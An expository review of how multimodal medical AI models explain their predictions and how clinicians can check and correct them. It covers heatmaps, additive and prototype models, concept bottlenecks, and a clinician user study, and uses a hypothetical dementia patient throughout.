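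Changing facts in the written reasoning changed the answer as expected in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. As a control, the reasoning was reworded without changing any facts, and under 3% of answers changed. So the written reasoning usually, but not always, affected the answer as expected. Swapping left and right had the least effect, which is worrying in medicine.

When Bhowal and Mahanta instead gave the model the same edited text as outside evidence, the figures fell to 33.3% and 55.9%.

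A high score on this test shows that the answer depends on the reasoning, but not that the reasoning came from the image. The image stayed the same while the text changed, so models with high scores often gave answers that matched a false statement rather than the image.

Removing or replacing the image tests that second link. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify mammograms, give their confidence and explain their answers. When they repeated the questions with an unrelated photograph, a blank grey picture or no image, the models' confidence did not fall. Changing the order of the multiple-choice options, which should make no difference, changed most of the models' answers.

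The reasons usually agreed with the answers, but often both were wrong. In one case, a model gave the correct category, which calls for more imaging, but described the breast as normal. Another model also described the breast as normal and chose the matching category, which was wrong. A score based on accuracy would favor the first model, even though its description contradicted its answer. Nam and colleagues tested four small, open models that are far behind today's best, so these error rates may not apply to stronger models.

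None of these models received laboratory values. Kamalov's dementia model comes closer to Mrs Berg's situation, because it used spinal-fluid results as well as brain measurements. Four language models turned its Shapley values into 51,200 short reports for a memory clinic. The language models never received the scans, so a report could accurately reflect only the table of scores, and that table might assign importance to a test the patient never had.

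The three smaller, open language models got the direction of an effect wrong in 12% to 14% of their claims, for example by writing that a result raised the risk when the result had lowered it. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made two such errors in 4,228 claims. Other language models did most of the checking for these errors, but a physician confirmed the annotations for 50 reports.

Kamalov also tested statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov had hidden the results on purpose, and so could restore each one and see whether the probability moved by at least 10 percentage points. Without special instructions, these statements were right 39% of the time for the open models and 17% for Sonnet 5.5. A program that checked each claim and sent errors back for correction raised the figures to 69% and 99.9%. But the program used the hidden results, so it couldn't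 do the same for Mrs Berg, whose APOE result is missing. Her clinic could instead run the model with each possible APOE result and report how much the prediction varied.

The two kinds of test would also work on a model that receives her scan and blood results. A developer could change her p-tau217 from 0.75 to 0.25 and see whether the answer and the stated reasons changed together. The developer could also replace her scan with another patient's to see whether a sentence about her hippocampus depended on how it looked in her own scan.

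### Finding faults in a model

An imperfect explanation can still be useful to developers, who can treat it as a clue and follow it up across thousands of scans. For example, heatmaps suggested that Herzog's stroke network was using brain scans as a proxy for age, and the team learned from them even though nobody had shown that every highlighted spot was right. A doctor with one patient usually has no way to test the explanation.

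Jaheen's study provides better evidence that heatmaps can reflect what a model learned. Its heatmaps located cancers less well in dense breasts, and the cause could have been the heatmaps, the networks or the kinds of cancer involved. Cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as tiny calcium specks, which the heatmaps located poorly regardless of breast density. Differences like this explained about half or more of the gap. When the networks had random weights, the gap disappeared for Grad-CAM heatmaps, so that gap depended on what the networks had learned.

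Jaheen then covered each cancer with an imitation of the surrounding tissue and measured how much more the network's score fell than when other parts of the breast were covered. This difference was smaller in dense breasts, and part of that gap remained after accounting for the kinds of cancer. The networks were therefore relying less on the cancer itself in patients with dense breasts, whose mammograms are hardest to read. The heatmaps had suggested this, but the covering test was needed to show that the networks were partly responsible.

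Scores for table entries can give similar clues. Yu's team found that FT-Transformer, using only the clinical table, gave about 11% of total importance to entries with little medical connection to heart disease, including codes for laxatives and mineral supplements. They suspect that it had learned noise from too little data. FT-Mamba gave no high scores to such entries and had a higher AUC, but two networks are too few to show that these entries caused the difference in AUC.

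Developers can be misled too. Khandelwal's and Rauchmann's teams both took sensible-looking explanations as evidence that their models were sound. An odd heatmap is a reason to investigate, but a sensible one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because a faulty model can produce it too. Rauchmann's team could learn more by erasing the hippocampus from their test scans and checking whether the predicted severity changes.

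## Can a model be built so that its reasoning is readable?

Developers can make a model's reasoning readable for the clinical table by having the model add up one number per entry and showing the doctor exactly those numbers. They have only partly succeeded for the image. A readable model can show how much the scan added to the prediction, and sometimes which region or finding that number came from, but a neural network still measures the scan.

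### One curve per entry

PANIC, the dementia model by Wolf and colleagues, is an additive model, which means that it only adds up separate contributions. It calculates a score for each of its three groups (normal, mildly impaired and demented):

score = starting value + 41 table terms + similarity to prototype 1 + similarity to prototype 2

It then converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

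P(group) = e^(score for that group) / sum of e^(score) over the three groups

The log-odds of dementia against normal are the dementia score minus the normal score. A contribution of +0.5 to the dementia score therefore can't be interpreted on its own, because the same entry may also add 0.5 to the normal score and cancel it out. A useful display has to show the difference between the two contributions.

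PANIC feeds each numerical entry, such as age or a spinal-fluid result, alone into its own small network. Developers can plot that network's output for every possible value as a curve. Sex and the 31 genetic variants each get a simple weight. For a missing entry, PANIC uses a constant for each group, learned from past patients who lacked that result. Mrs Berg's missing APOE result would have its own line in the sum, which is better than a hidden guess. But the constant would reflect why volunteers in a research study lacked the test, and patients at her clinic may lack it for other reasons.

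PANIC handles the PET scan in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the scan into a coarse grid of features.
2. For each prototype, the network produces a mask with values between 0 and 1, which marks where the prototype's pattern might be.
3. It multiplies the features by the mask and averages them over the grid, which gives a list of 64 numbers.
4. It compares this list, *z*, with the prototype's own list, *p*, by cosine similarity: (p · z) / (|p| × |z|).

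Training pulls a scan's list towards a prototype of the correct group and away from prototypes of other groups. Before each evaluation, the developers replace every prototype with the closest list from a real training scan in the same group. A doctor can then look at that training scan, with the relevant region marked, next to the patient's scan.

The idea comes from ProtoPNet, a 2019 network for recognising birds that is described in *This looks like what?*, a survey of such models (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025). ProtoPNet compares every patch of a photograph with each stored prototype, such as a beak, keeps the best match for each prototype and adds up these matches with positive weights. Because a patch covers only one place, ProtoPNet would need separate prototypes for the left and right hippocampus, whereas a single PANIC mask can cover both.

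### How far the scan can move the answer

PANIC's equations limit the scan's influence. The features in step 3 and the mask are always positive, so all 64 numbers are positive. The prototypes are copies of such lists. Two lists of positive numbers can't point in opposite directions, so each similarity lies between 0 and 1. With two prototypes per group, the scan adds between 0 and 2 to each score.

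The scan can therefore shift the log-odds of dementia against normal by at most 2 in either direction, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 7.4. If the other evidence were evenly balanced, the scan could move the probability of dementia up to 88% or down to 12%. If the table already put the log-odds at 3 (a 95% probability of dementia), the most normal-looking scan would only lower the probability to 73%. This limits the harm from a blurred or damaged scan, but it also means that even a scan that clearly points to one diagnosis can't reverse the prediction when the table strongly favours the other.

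The table terms have no such limit, although training discourages large values. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a 71-year-old whose age someone mistyped as 30. The age term in the dementia score rises from −0.14 to 3.28, a bigger change than any scan could cause. Nobody in the data was under 55, so the curve is meaningless at 30. A doctor looking at the list of contributions would see that age had outweighed everything else and could find the typing error.

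The limit also affects how to read PANIC's ranking of inputs by average contribution, which put the PET scan first. Terms from the clinical table can be positive or negative, but the scan's contribution is always positive. If every scan had a similarity of 0.5 to every prototype, the scan would add 1.0 to every score and rank near the top without distinguishing between patients. The ranking may therefore overstate how much PANIC learned from the scans.

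### What a plain sum leaves out

In the example used earlier to divide up a prediction, Mrs Berg's scan was worth 1.2 in log-odds on its own and her table 1.0, with another 0.8 from the combination. An additive model with the same separate effects would give this:

| Part of the sum | Contribution to the log-odds of amyloid |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.0 |
| Brain scan | +1.2 |
| Age | +0.2 |
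| p-tau217 | +0.8 |
| **Total** | **+1.2** |

That is a probability of 77%, compared with 88% for the model that includes the interaction. Her doctor could read every line, but the model could not give shrinkage more weight when p-tau217 is also raised, as hers is.

The gap would be smaller in practice, because developers would fit the additive model to the data from scratch and get different weights. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of patients with findings like Mrs Berg's in both inputs, in the scan only, in the table only and in neither, and their true log-odds are 2.0, 0.2, 0.0 and −1.0 respectively. The additive model with the smallest squared error starts at −1.2 and adds 1.6 for the scan finding and 1.4 for the table finding. Mrs Berg's total is then 1.8, or 86%, which is close to the true 88%. A patient with only the scan finding gets 60%, when the true figure is 55%.

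The new weights are the same as the Shapley values for the earlier model, since both methods split the interaction equally. But they don't describe any actual patient, because the scan finding is worth 1.2 when the table is normal and 2.0 when it isn't, and the model uses 1.6 for everyone.

Developers can add interactions back in and still plot them. Wolf and colleagues mention explainable boosting machines, which are additive models with extra terms for pairs of inputs. PANIC's 41 table entries would produce 820 possible pairs, too many to read in practice.

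### Odds ratios beside an image network

Some stroke models use an older and simpler form for the table. Herzog, Kook and colleagues (2022), in *Deep transformation models for functional outcome prediction after acute ischemic stroke*, combined ordinary regression with an image network to predict disability three months after a stroke. The outcome has seven levels, from no symptoms to death, so the model learns six cut points, θ₁ to θ₆:

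P(level *k* or better) = logistic(θ_k − scan term − (weight₁ × entry₁) − (weight₂ × entry₂) − …)

Suppose the cut point for living independently is 1.5, the scan term is 0.5 and the terms from the table add up to 0.4. The log-odds are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the patient has a 65% chance of living independently. A positive weight means that a higher value predicts a worse outcome. The developers standardized age and stroke severity, so the odds ratio for each gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

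A straight line is a stronger assumption than PANIC's curves, so the team checked whether it held for age. A flexible curve was flat up to about 75 and then rose, but the data were also compatible with a straight line. The team also tried a version in which the scan sets each of the six cut points separately. In that version, a scan can affect the risk of death differently from the risk of mild disability, but the doctor no longer gets a single number for the scan.

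Combining several networks usually improves predictions, but how developers average them affects how readable the combined model is. Herzog's team averaged the models' outputs before applying the logistic function, when each output is still a sum. The average of several sums is also a sum, so the combined model still has one weight per entry, which it would not have if they had averaged the final probabilities.

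The strongest predictors were disability before the stroke and the severity of symptoms on admission. Adding the scans hardly changed their weights, which is reassuring because it suggests that the scans and the clinical data weren't contributing the same information to the prediction.

The newer version by Herzog and colleagues, which predicts only whether the outcome is good or bad, shows how easily a readable weight can be misread. The text describes the odds ratios as changes in the odds of a favourable outcome, but the main equation subtracts the weights, which makes them changes in the odds of an unfavourable one. Readers can guess the right direction for stroke severity, but less easily for high cholesterol or smoking, where the data might show a surprising effect.

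The scan's term still needs heatmaps to explain it, and these can mislead in a way peculiar to additive models. Herzog's team report that the heatmaps were often nearly blank in patients with strong clinical predictors, and take this as a sign that the model relied less on their scans. But the image network never receives the clinical data, so a severe admission score can't change the scan's term. A more likely cause is that the heatmaps measure influence on the probability, and a small change in log-odds moves the probability about five times as much near 50% as near 95%. Two patients' scans could therefore contribute equally to their sums and still produce a much fainter heatmap for the patient near 95%.

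### Findings first, then the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model splits the work in two. In the description by Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, a set of detectors first estimates the probability that each named finding, or concept, is present in the image. A second model then predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone:

P(diagnosis) = h(g₁(image), g₂(image), …, g_m(image))

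Here g₁ to g_m are the detectors and *h* is the second model, often a simple weighted sum. For a suspicious mole, the concepts might be dots and streaks. A dermatologist can see whether the mole has streaks, check that streaks raise the predicted risk of melanoma, and correct a wrong value by hand.

Someone has to label every concept in every training image, so a task with 20 concepts takes about 20 times as much labeling as one with a single diagnosis. SkinCon, the most used medical dataset with concept labels, has 3,230 images and 48 concepts, or about 155,000 labels. The labeling work is probably why so much of the research isn't medical. Of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed, 72 used a dataset of bird photographs and 15 used SkinCon.

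*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents HyperCBM, a model designed to need fewer images with concept labels. HyperCBM estimates the concept labels of an unlabelled image from the most similar labelled ones and lets related concepts influence each other. The table compares its diagnostic accuracy when all training images had concept labels with that of a ResNet, an ordinary image network without concepts. None of the models received clinical data.

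| Images | Test images (about) | Plain concept bottleneck | HyperCBM | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placenta ultrasound | 134 | 75.9% | 79.9% | 78.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 51 | 71.0% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Skin | 641 | 72.4% | 77.5% | 77.9% |

The plain concept model was 2.4 to 5.5 points worse than the ResNet, and HyperCBM roughly matched the ResNet. HyperCBM still reached 78.8% when only 40% of the placenta images had concept labels.

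The gaps are less informative than they look. On breast ultrasound, a three-point gap amounts to one or two patients. On the skin images, the plain model's accuracy was 72.4%, with the same spread, whether it had concept labels for 10%, 40% or all of the training images. It was probably giving every image the most common label. If so, its training failed, and we can learn little from the comparison about how much accuracy a model loses by being readable.

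HyperCBM also regains its accuracy partly by being less readable. It bases the diagnosis on a list of numbers for each concept, where the plain model uses a single probability. The concept probabilities that a doctor would read were not very good. On the skin images, their average AUC was only 0.62. They were right 90% of the time, but high accuracy is easy to reach when most findings are absent from most images. A dermatologist could therefore get the right diagnosis with unreliable reasons.

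A concept model could also take clinical data. The network would turn Mrs Berg's scan into named findings, such as "shrunken hippocampus: 80%", which would be added to the row containing her age and p-tau217. CaRi-Heart already works similarly, with its inflammation score as the named finding. Its developers defined that measurement in advance, so no detector had to learn it from labels.

### Newer designs

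Few prototype models use more than one kind of data. Of the 53 papers in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues, 42 dealt with images and one was classed as multimodal. *Patch-based Intuitive Multimodal Prototypes Network (PIMPNet) for Alzheimer's Disease classification* (2024) adds age to a prototype model for brain MRI by giving it five prototype ages, spaced evenly from 40 to 90. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) builds prototypes for tables alone. The model first sorts test results into medical categories, which makes a prototype easy to put into words but loses detail. If the category were "raised", Mrs Berg's 0.75 pg/mL would count the same as 1.5.

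Other designs make the combining step readable. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) sends each input, and each combination of inputs, along its own route. A route's contribution is its activation for the patient multiplied by a coefficient for the outcome. This would show an interaction like Mrs Berg's separately, but not what the model had found in the scan. The cancer model by Eijpe and colleagues also has readable components, but working out how much each one contributed still requires SHAP.

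*SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to handling images and clinical data in the same way. It used CT scans and 81 clinical features from 751 people with COVID-19 to predict who would become severely ill. For each patient, one network selects 30 of the scan's 100 patches and another selects 20 of the 81 features. An ordinary network then makes the prediction from the selected patches and features. The doctor can see which ones the model used, but not how it used them.

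Even this is weaker than it sounds, because the selecting network receives the whole scan and its choice of patches could itself carry information. In an extreme case, it could pick patches from the top row for severe patients and from the bottom row for mild ones, and the final network could read the answer from their positions. When the team kept only the selected patches, the model's confidence fell by 30 points on average. This was a smaller drop than with LIME (36) and SHAP (48) on a similar network, but if the model had ignored the other patches, removing them shouldn't have mattered. The selection may have reduced their influence without eliminating it.

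### Does readability cost accuracy?

Wolf and colleagues say that a readable model needn't be less accurate. They compare PANIC with DAFT, which uses the clinical data to change how the network processes the image. PANIC's balanced accuracy over the three groups was 60.7%, against 56.2% for DAFT. Each figure had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points across test groups, as large as the difference between the models. This is decent evidence that PANIC was no worse than DAFT on this dataset, but weak evidence that it was better.

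The stroke results are more persuasive because they include a fully readable model. In the newer study, plain regression on the clinical table had an AUC of 0.809. A model using only the scan scored 0.714, and one using both scored 0.812. On a measure of how good the predicted probabilities were, the table alone did slightly better than the combination. The 2022 study of the same 407 patients also found no clear benefit from adding the scans. In that study, Herzog's team argued that developers should accept a less readable model only if it predicts substantially better. By that rule, they should have left the scan out.

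SMILE's accuracy of 92.4% was 9.1 points higher than the best earlier model's, but this comparison overstates its advantage. Labeling every patient mild would have been 73% accurate, and three of the four models SMILE was compared with did no better than that. By AUC, SMILE led the strongest of them by 3.5 points.

The team also gives a theoretical argument. The difference between a model's error on training patients and on new ones grows roughly with

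√((information kept from the inputs + 1) / number of patients)

so keeping less information should make results on new patients closer to those in training. That is a good reason to discard noise. But a model that discards too much will do badly on the training patients as well, and the formula puts no limit on that loss.

Results for image-only models are mixed. In *GL-ICNN* (2025), Kang and colleagues combined an image network with an explainable boosting machine and reported results comparable to those of black-box models for Alzheimer's disease. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that prototype models in general are not yet competitive, and say they are also harder to train and often slower. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, cites several prototype models that match black-box models on their own benchmarks but require more complicated designs and training.

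Skirzyński and colleagues generated their own data, so they could control the conditions more closely. In one task, models sorted pictures of cartoon robots into two types. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. A concept model was right 84.5% of the time when its list of concepts contained exactly those that determined the answer, and 77.6% when the list left out some foot shapes. In another task, models checked whether Sudoku boards were valid and could decline to answer when unsure. A board is valid if it satisfies 27 simple rules, and the concept model had a detector for each. At a required accuracy of 99%, the concept model answered for about 80% of the boards and the ordinary network for under 3%.

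How much accuracy a model loses by being readable seems to depend mainly on whether its readable parts capture what decides the answer. The loss is almost zero when a clinical table holds most of the information, as it did for stroke, but some loss is likely when the diagnosis depends on subtle image patterns that nobody has named. *Deep Prototype Learning* rightly recommends comparing readable and unreadable versions with the same image network and training labels. PANIC's comparison with DAFT doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because the two models also combine the inputs differently.

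### Can a reader be misled?

A doctor can read every number in a model like PANIC and still misunderstand it. Prototypes are the clearest example. From a similarity of 0.44, the doctor can't tell whether an image matches the prototype in shape, brightness or texture. Elhadri and colleagues describe a bird model that gave similarities of 0.96 and above to pairs of image parts that looked quite different to people. In a set of skin photographs, coloured patches appeared only next to benign lesions, and a prototype model learned to treat the patches as a sign that a lesion was benign. That prototype was easy to spot, but a match based on the noise pattern of one hospital's scanner would be invisible.

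Prototypes also change when developers retrain the same model from a different random start, so a doctor shouldn't treat a prototype as a discovery about the disease. This variation doesn't make any one explanation unfaithful.

Concept scores can carry hidden information, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a network gives "shrunken hippocampus" a score of 0.81 for one patient and 0.84 for another. A doctor would read both as "yes". But if the network learned to give slightly higher scores to older patients, the second part of the model could use the difference to estimate age without anything on the screen showing it.

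Skirzyński and colleagues tested for this in models whose concepts came from automatic methods. They rounded each score to yes or no, which left the model's stated findings unchanged. Accuracy dropped about as much as when they replaced the scores with the true answers, so the models had been relying on the exact decimals. HyperCBM shows signs of the same problem. When its developers set every placenta finding with a score above 0.1 to zero, the AUC for the diagnosis fell from 0.87 to 0.70. This shows that the findings mattered, but with hardly any left the model still did much better than guessing, probably because its lists for "absent" findings also contain information from the image.

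Several readable explanations may also fit equally well. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) made an artificial dataset that seven different sets of concepts could explain. They suggest offering an expert several sets to choose from. That would make a model easier to use, but an expert who picks the most familiar explanation hasn't shown that it is the true one.

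A curve or weight can be readable and still be wrong. In PANIC, the genetic variant rs28834970 lowered the predicted odds of Alzheimer's disease instead of raising them. Wolf's team noticed this because they could read the weight, and they call it a misconception. They may be right, since the weight for a single variant in a study of 1,245 people is bound to be noisy.

But a reversed weight isn't always a mistake. Each weight in an additive model describes an entry's effect when the other entries stay the same. If a variant causes disease by raising tau, and the table already includes tau, the variant may add no further information, and chance can then push its weight below zero. The model could predict well and still give a geneticist the wrong impression. Deleting the term from PANIC would be easy, but the team would have to retest the model to see whether its predictions improved or worsened.

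## How can a clinician check and correct a prediction?

A clinician can check most of the facts behind a prediction and some of the findings in the image, but can rarely check the prediction itself. Some models also let the clinician override a finding, and they recompute the prediction. This can fix a wrong prediction, but even a correct override sometimes makes the prediction worse.

### The argument from verifiability

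*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only as far as it lets them verify the model's answer. "Better" here means that the person and the model together do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

Their main example is a model that answers whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If the model answers only "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, the person can check the answer in seconds by tracing the route, and needs to solve the maze only if the route runs into a wall.

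When answers are this easy to verify, even a poor model is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 80% of the time working with a model that is right 10% of the time. The person recognises and accepts every correct answer, then solves the other 90% of cases with the usual 80% accuracy. Together they are right 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of the time. A list of influential factors can't help in this way because it shows how the model reached its answer, not whether the answer is right.

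Fok and Weld compare 29 tests of explanations from published studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the model's answer, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The five successful tests involved a maze and four kinds of question answering. Only one of the 29 tests was medical, and it was not one of the five successes.

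Fok and Weld's argument is about single decisions. They accept that explanations can also help developers find faults, auditors inspect a model and researchers learn from one. For a single decision, they think faithfulness matters less than verifiability, since a route through a maze is just as good however the model found it. This is less convincing for Mrs Berg. Nothing on the screen can settle whether she has amyloid, so her doctor needs to know what actually went into the 80%, at least to avoid counting the blood test twice.

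Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. An explanation that brought a junior doctor up to the model's level would help patients, even if the doctor and model together did no better than the model alone. Fok and Weld agree that such an improvement could be worthwhile, but suspect that explanations often produce it by making people trust the model whether or not it is right.

An explanation might also help by exposing a mistake, as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom works. Many wrong answers come with plausible reasons, and a model can give a bad reason for a correct answer, which leads the doctor to reject it. Even a doctor who rightly rejects an answer has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

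They do allow for partial verification, since a drawing of 90% of the route would still save time. Similarly, an explanation in Kelly's study alerted a psychologist to an overlooked answer without proving the diagnosis. For medicine, the most useful form of the argument is probably that an explanation helps when it leads the doctor to something they can look up.

### What Mrs Berg's doctor can check

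A model that uses a scan and a table allows three kinds of check:

- **Are the table values right and up to date?** The doctor can settle this from the patient's record in seconds, and would catch an error like the mistyped age in the PANIC example.
- **Is the finding visible in the scan?** If the model names a shrunken hippocampus, a radiologist can look for it or measure it. A heatmap gives the radiologist no named finding to look for. The check also depends on skill. Fok and Weld cite research on human groups, in which a correct answer wins people over only if they know enough to recognise it.
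- **Does the evidence support the conclusion?** The doctor can check the direction of each effect, since a raised p-tau217 should raise the probability of amyloid. The size is another matter. Nobody can tell from one patient whether the blood test should add 1.3 to the log-odds or 0.9.

A clinician usually can't check a prediction against the true answer. A PET scan would show whether Mrs Berg has amyloid, but the prediction was meant to help decide whether she needs that scan.

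A clinician can't check a five-year risk prediction on the day of the decision, and often can't afterwards either. If a model gives a patient a 10% risk of a heart attack and the patient has one, 10% may still have been a good estimate. Testing the estimate requires a group of patients. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 100 should have a heart attack, unless treatment prevents some of them.

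Researchers often judge whether a doctor was right to follow a model's advice by whether the advice turned out to be correct. Fok and Weld object that two identical patients can have different outcomes, so the same decision would be judged appropriate for one and not for the other. They would instead ask whether the doctor had good reason, at the time, to expect the model to do better than the doctor would alone. For a long-term risk, that reason has to come from the model's record with similar patients.

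### Overriding a finding

Concept bottleneck models let a doctor edit the findings behind a prediction, which a heatmap does not. They predict named findings first, then use those findings to predict the diagnosis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of a radiologist grading knee arthritis with such a model. If the radiologist changes a finding, the model updates the grade accordingly.

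Suppose Mrs Berg's model worked this way (the numbers are invented):

1. A detector gives "shrunken hippocampus" a probability of 0.8. The finding has a weight of 1.5, so it adds 1.2 to the log-odds of amyloid. The starting value is −1.3, the blood test adds 1.3 and the memory test adds 0.2. The total is 1.4, or 80%.
2. A radiologist looks at the scan, judges the hippocampus normal for her age and sets the finding to 0.
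3. The model repeats the sum with the new value. The total falls to 0.2, or 55%.

In a weighted sum like this one, the log-odds change by

weight × (corrected value − estimated value)

which here is 1.5 × (0 − 0.8) = −1.2. If the radiologist had confirmed the shrinkage instead, the value would have risen from 0.8 to 1 and the probability from 80% to 85%.

### Appendicitis and ovarian ultrasound

*Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis* (Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of this kind for children with suspected appendicitis, built using 1,709 ultrasound images from 579 patients. AIM-AHEAD's *Regensburg Pediatric Appendicitis* describes similar data from a German children's hospital, where a child could have between 1 and 15 ultrasound views, along with laboratory tests, examination results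 and findings that experts had recorded from the ultrasound.

An ordinary concept model is unsuitable for these data because a finding may be visible in only one of several views, and the list of findings may leave out something that matters for the diagnosis. Marcinkevičs and colleagues extended the model to handle both problems. The extended model's AUC for the diagnosis was 0.80, about the same as that of similar networks without readable findings. So the doctors would lose little accuracy by using a model they can correct, but this AUC is for uncorrected predictions and doesn't show how much their corrections would add.

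Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, used corrections to improve a model for ovarian ultrasound at the Mayo Clinic. They had 361 samples for training, 164 for testing, and another 644 from outside the original data. They took an existing image network and added a layer of 34 concepts, such as fluid in the abdomen, solid parts and small growths on the wall of a cyst. Clinical experts helped choose the concepts.

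An algorithm, rather than a doctor, corrected each wrong prediction. It ranked the concepts by their influence on the output, switched the top one on or off, then tried every combination of the top two, and so on, until the prediction became correct. The team then retrained the last layer of the model on the altered concept values.

| Model | Accuracy, internal test | Accuracy, outside test |
|---|---|---|
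| Original network | 0.890 | 0.730 |
| Concept model before refinement | 0.850 | 0.740 |
| Concept model after refinement | 0.850 | 0.753 |

On the outside samples, refinement raised accuracy from 0.740 to 0.753, or about eight more correct answers, and the AUC stayed at 0.839. On the internal test, refinement changed nothing, and the concept model remained four points below the original network. In a second test with 1,000 chest X-rays, refinement raised accuracy from 57% to 59%.

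These gains are small and are weak evidence of how well doctors could correct predictions. The algorithm started from the right diagnosis and searched for findings that would produce it, whether or not the patient had them. For example, it could have added fluid to a scan that showed none. A doctor works from findings they can see to a diagnosis they don't yet know.

### Right corrections that make the answer worse

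Two errors in a model's findings can cancel out, so correcting only one can make the prediction worse. Suppose Mrs Berg's model had a second finding, "enlarged ventricles" (ventricles are the fluid-filled spaces in the brain), also with a weight of 1.5. The model scores her shrunken hippocampus at only 0.2 and her normal ventricles at 0.8. Together these add 1.5, the same as the correct scores would, so the prediction is 85%. If a radiologist corrects the ventricle score to 0 but overlooks the hippocampus, the prediction drops to 62%. It returns to 85% once someone corrects the hippocampus score as well.

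Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often correcting only some concepts makes predictions worse. They used bird photographs, with 50 concepts per model, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. The models had already been trained to predict well once all 50 concepts were correct. Even so, in 91.2% of the orders, predictions were at some point worse on average than with no corrections. When the team also penalised each individual correction that increased the error, the figure fell to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

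The 91.2% includes even very small increases in error, so it is less alarming than it sounds. On average, the worst point along the way was about as bad as lowering the probability of the right answer from 80% to 79.6%, but some individual cases may have been worse. The problem was greater when the list of concepts left out more of what determined the answer, as such lists are likely to do in medicine.

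It would be natural to train models so that corrections do less harm, but Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show why that goal can backfire. They split the effect of corrections in two:

error after = error before + harm − useful gain

A model that ignores every correction is useless, even though the corrections do no harm. Lai's team tested the effect of corrections on three collections of breast ultrasound images, without clinical data. Two experienced readers described each lesion in six fields, including margin and orientation, and a third settled their disagreements. Software then replaced the model's findings with the experts'.

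The team compared training for the average correction with training for the worst one. To isolate the response to corrections, they gave both models the same uncorrected predictions. Training for the worst case reduced the harm in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced the useful gain by more, so the corrected predictions were worse every time. A hospital that chose the model that did less harm would have picked the less helpful one on all three collections. It should ask for the harm, the gain, and the accuracy before and after correction.

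### Unfamiliar images

Corrections would be most valuable on images unlike those a model was trained on, because it makes the most mistakes there. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a concept model on one collection of skin photographs and tested it on another with more varied skin tones and rarer diseases. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 65.7%. On white blood cells, one model's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 37.4% when the staining and equipment changed.

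In a review of earlier work, He and colleagues also write that expert corrections do not consistently improve results on unfamiliar medical images, but they did not test this themselves. The direct evidence comes from *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), whose example uses bird photographs with added noise.

They found that the fault occurs in models that let extra information from the image bypass the named findings. This information raises accuracy on familiar images, because a list of findings is seldom complete. But it stays in the calculation after an expert corrects the findings, so if the image is noisy, it still distorts the answer even when every finding is right. Plain concept models, which use only the findings, were as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones once all the findings were correct.

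HyperCBM, which stores a list of numbers for each finding, may have the same weakness. A hospital can test for it by correcting every finding on a sample of its own scans and checking whether accuracy rises as much as it did on the developer's scans. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model that reduces the extra information when it is unsure of the findings, because uncertainty often means the image is unfamiliar.

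### AICare: checking a risk against the record

The fullest recent study of clinicians checking predictions uses health records but no images. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, which draws a patient's predicted risk as a curve over successive visits. A list beside the curve shows test results, each with an importance score. Clicking on a result adds its history to the curve. A language model writes a short summary, and a separate view compares the patient with others.

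Sixteen clinicians took part, 13 in kidney medicine (including two nurses and several trainees) and three in obstetrics. The kidney staff estimated the risk that patients with kidney failure would die within a year. The obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth in women expecting more than one baby. Each participant assessed ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same data. Nine used AICare first and seven used it second. The researchers deliberately included cases that the model had got wrong.

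| Measure | Without AICare | With AICare | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 16 |
| Correct assessments | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 |
| Time per case | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | 12 |

Only the changes in workload and confidence were larger than chance would easily explain. Correct assessments rose from 25 to 29 out of 40. The model alone was right in eight of the ten cases compared, so there is no sign that clinicians using the model did better than the model alone. The scoring was also crude, because an assessment counted as wrong if the clinician put the risk between 25% and 50% and the patient died.

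Clinicians linked their confidence to being able to inspect the evidence behind a prediction. One said that clicking on a point in time brought up all the key values, "and that enhances trust." A chief physician said they used AICare to check whether the data fitted their own reasoning. This link is plausible, but the study can't show that inspecting the evidence caused the rise in confidence, because AICare also supplied a prediction, graphs and a written summary.

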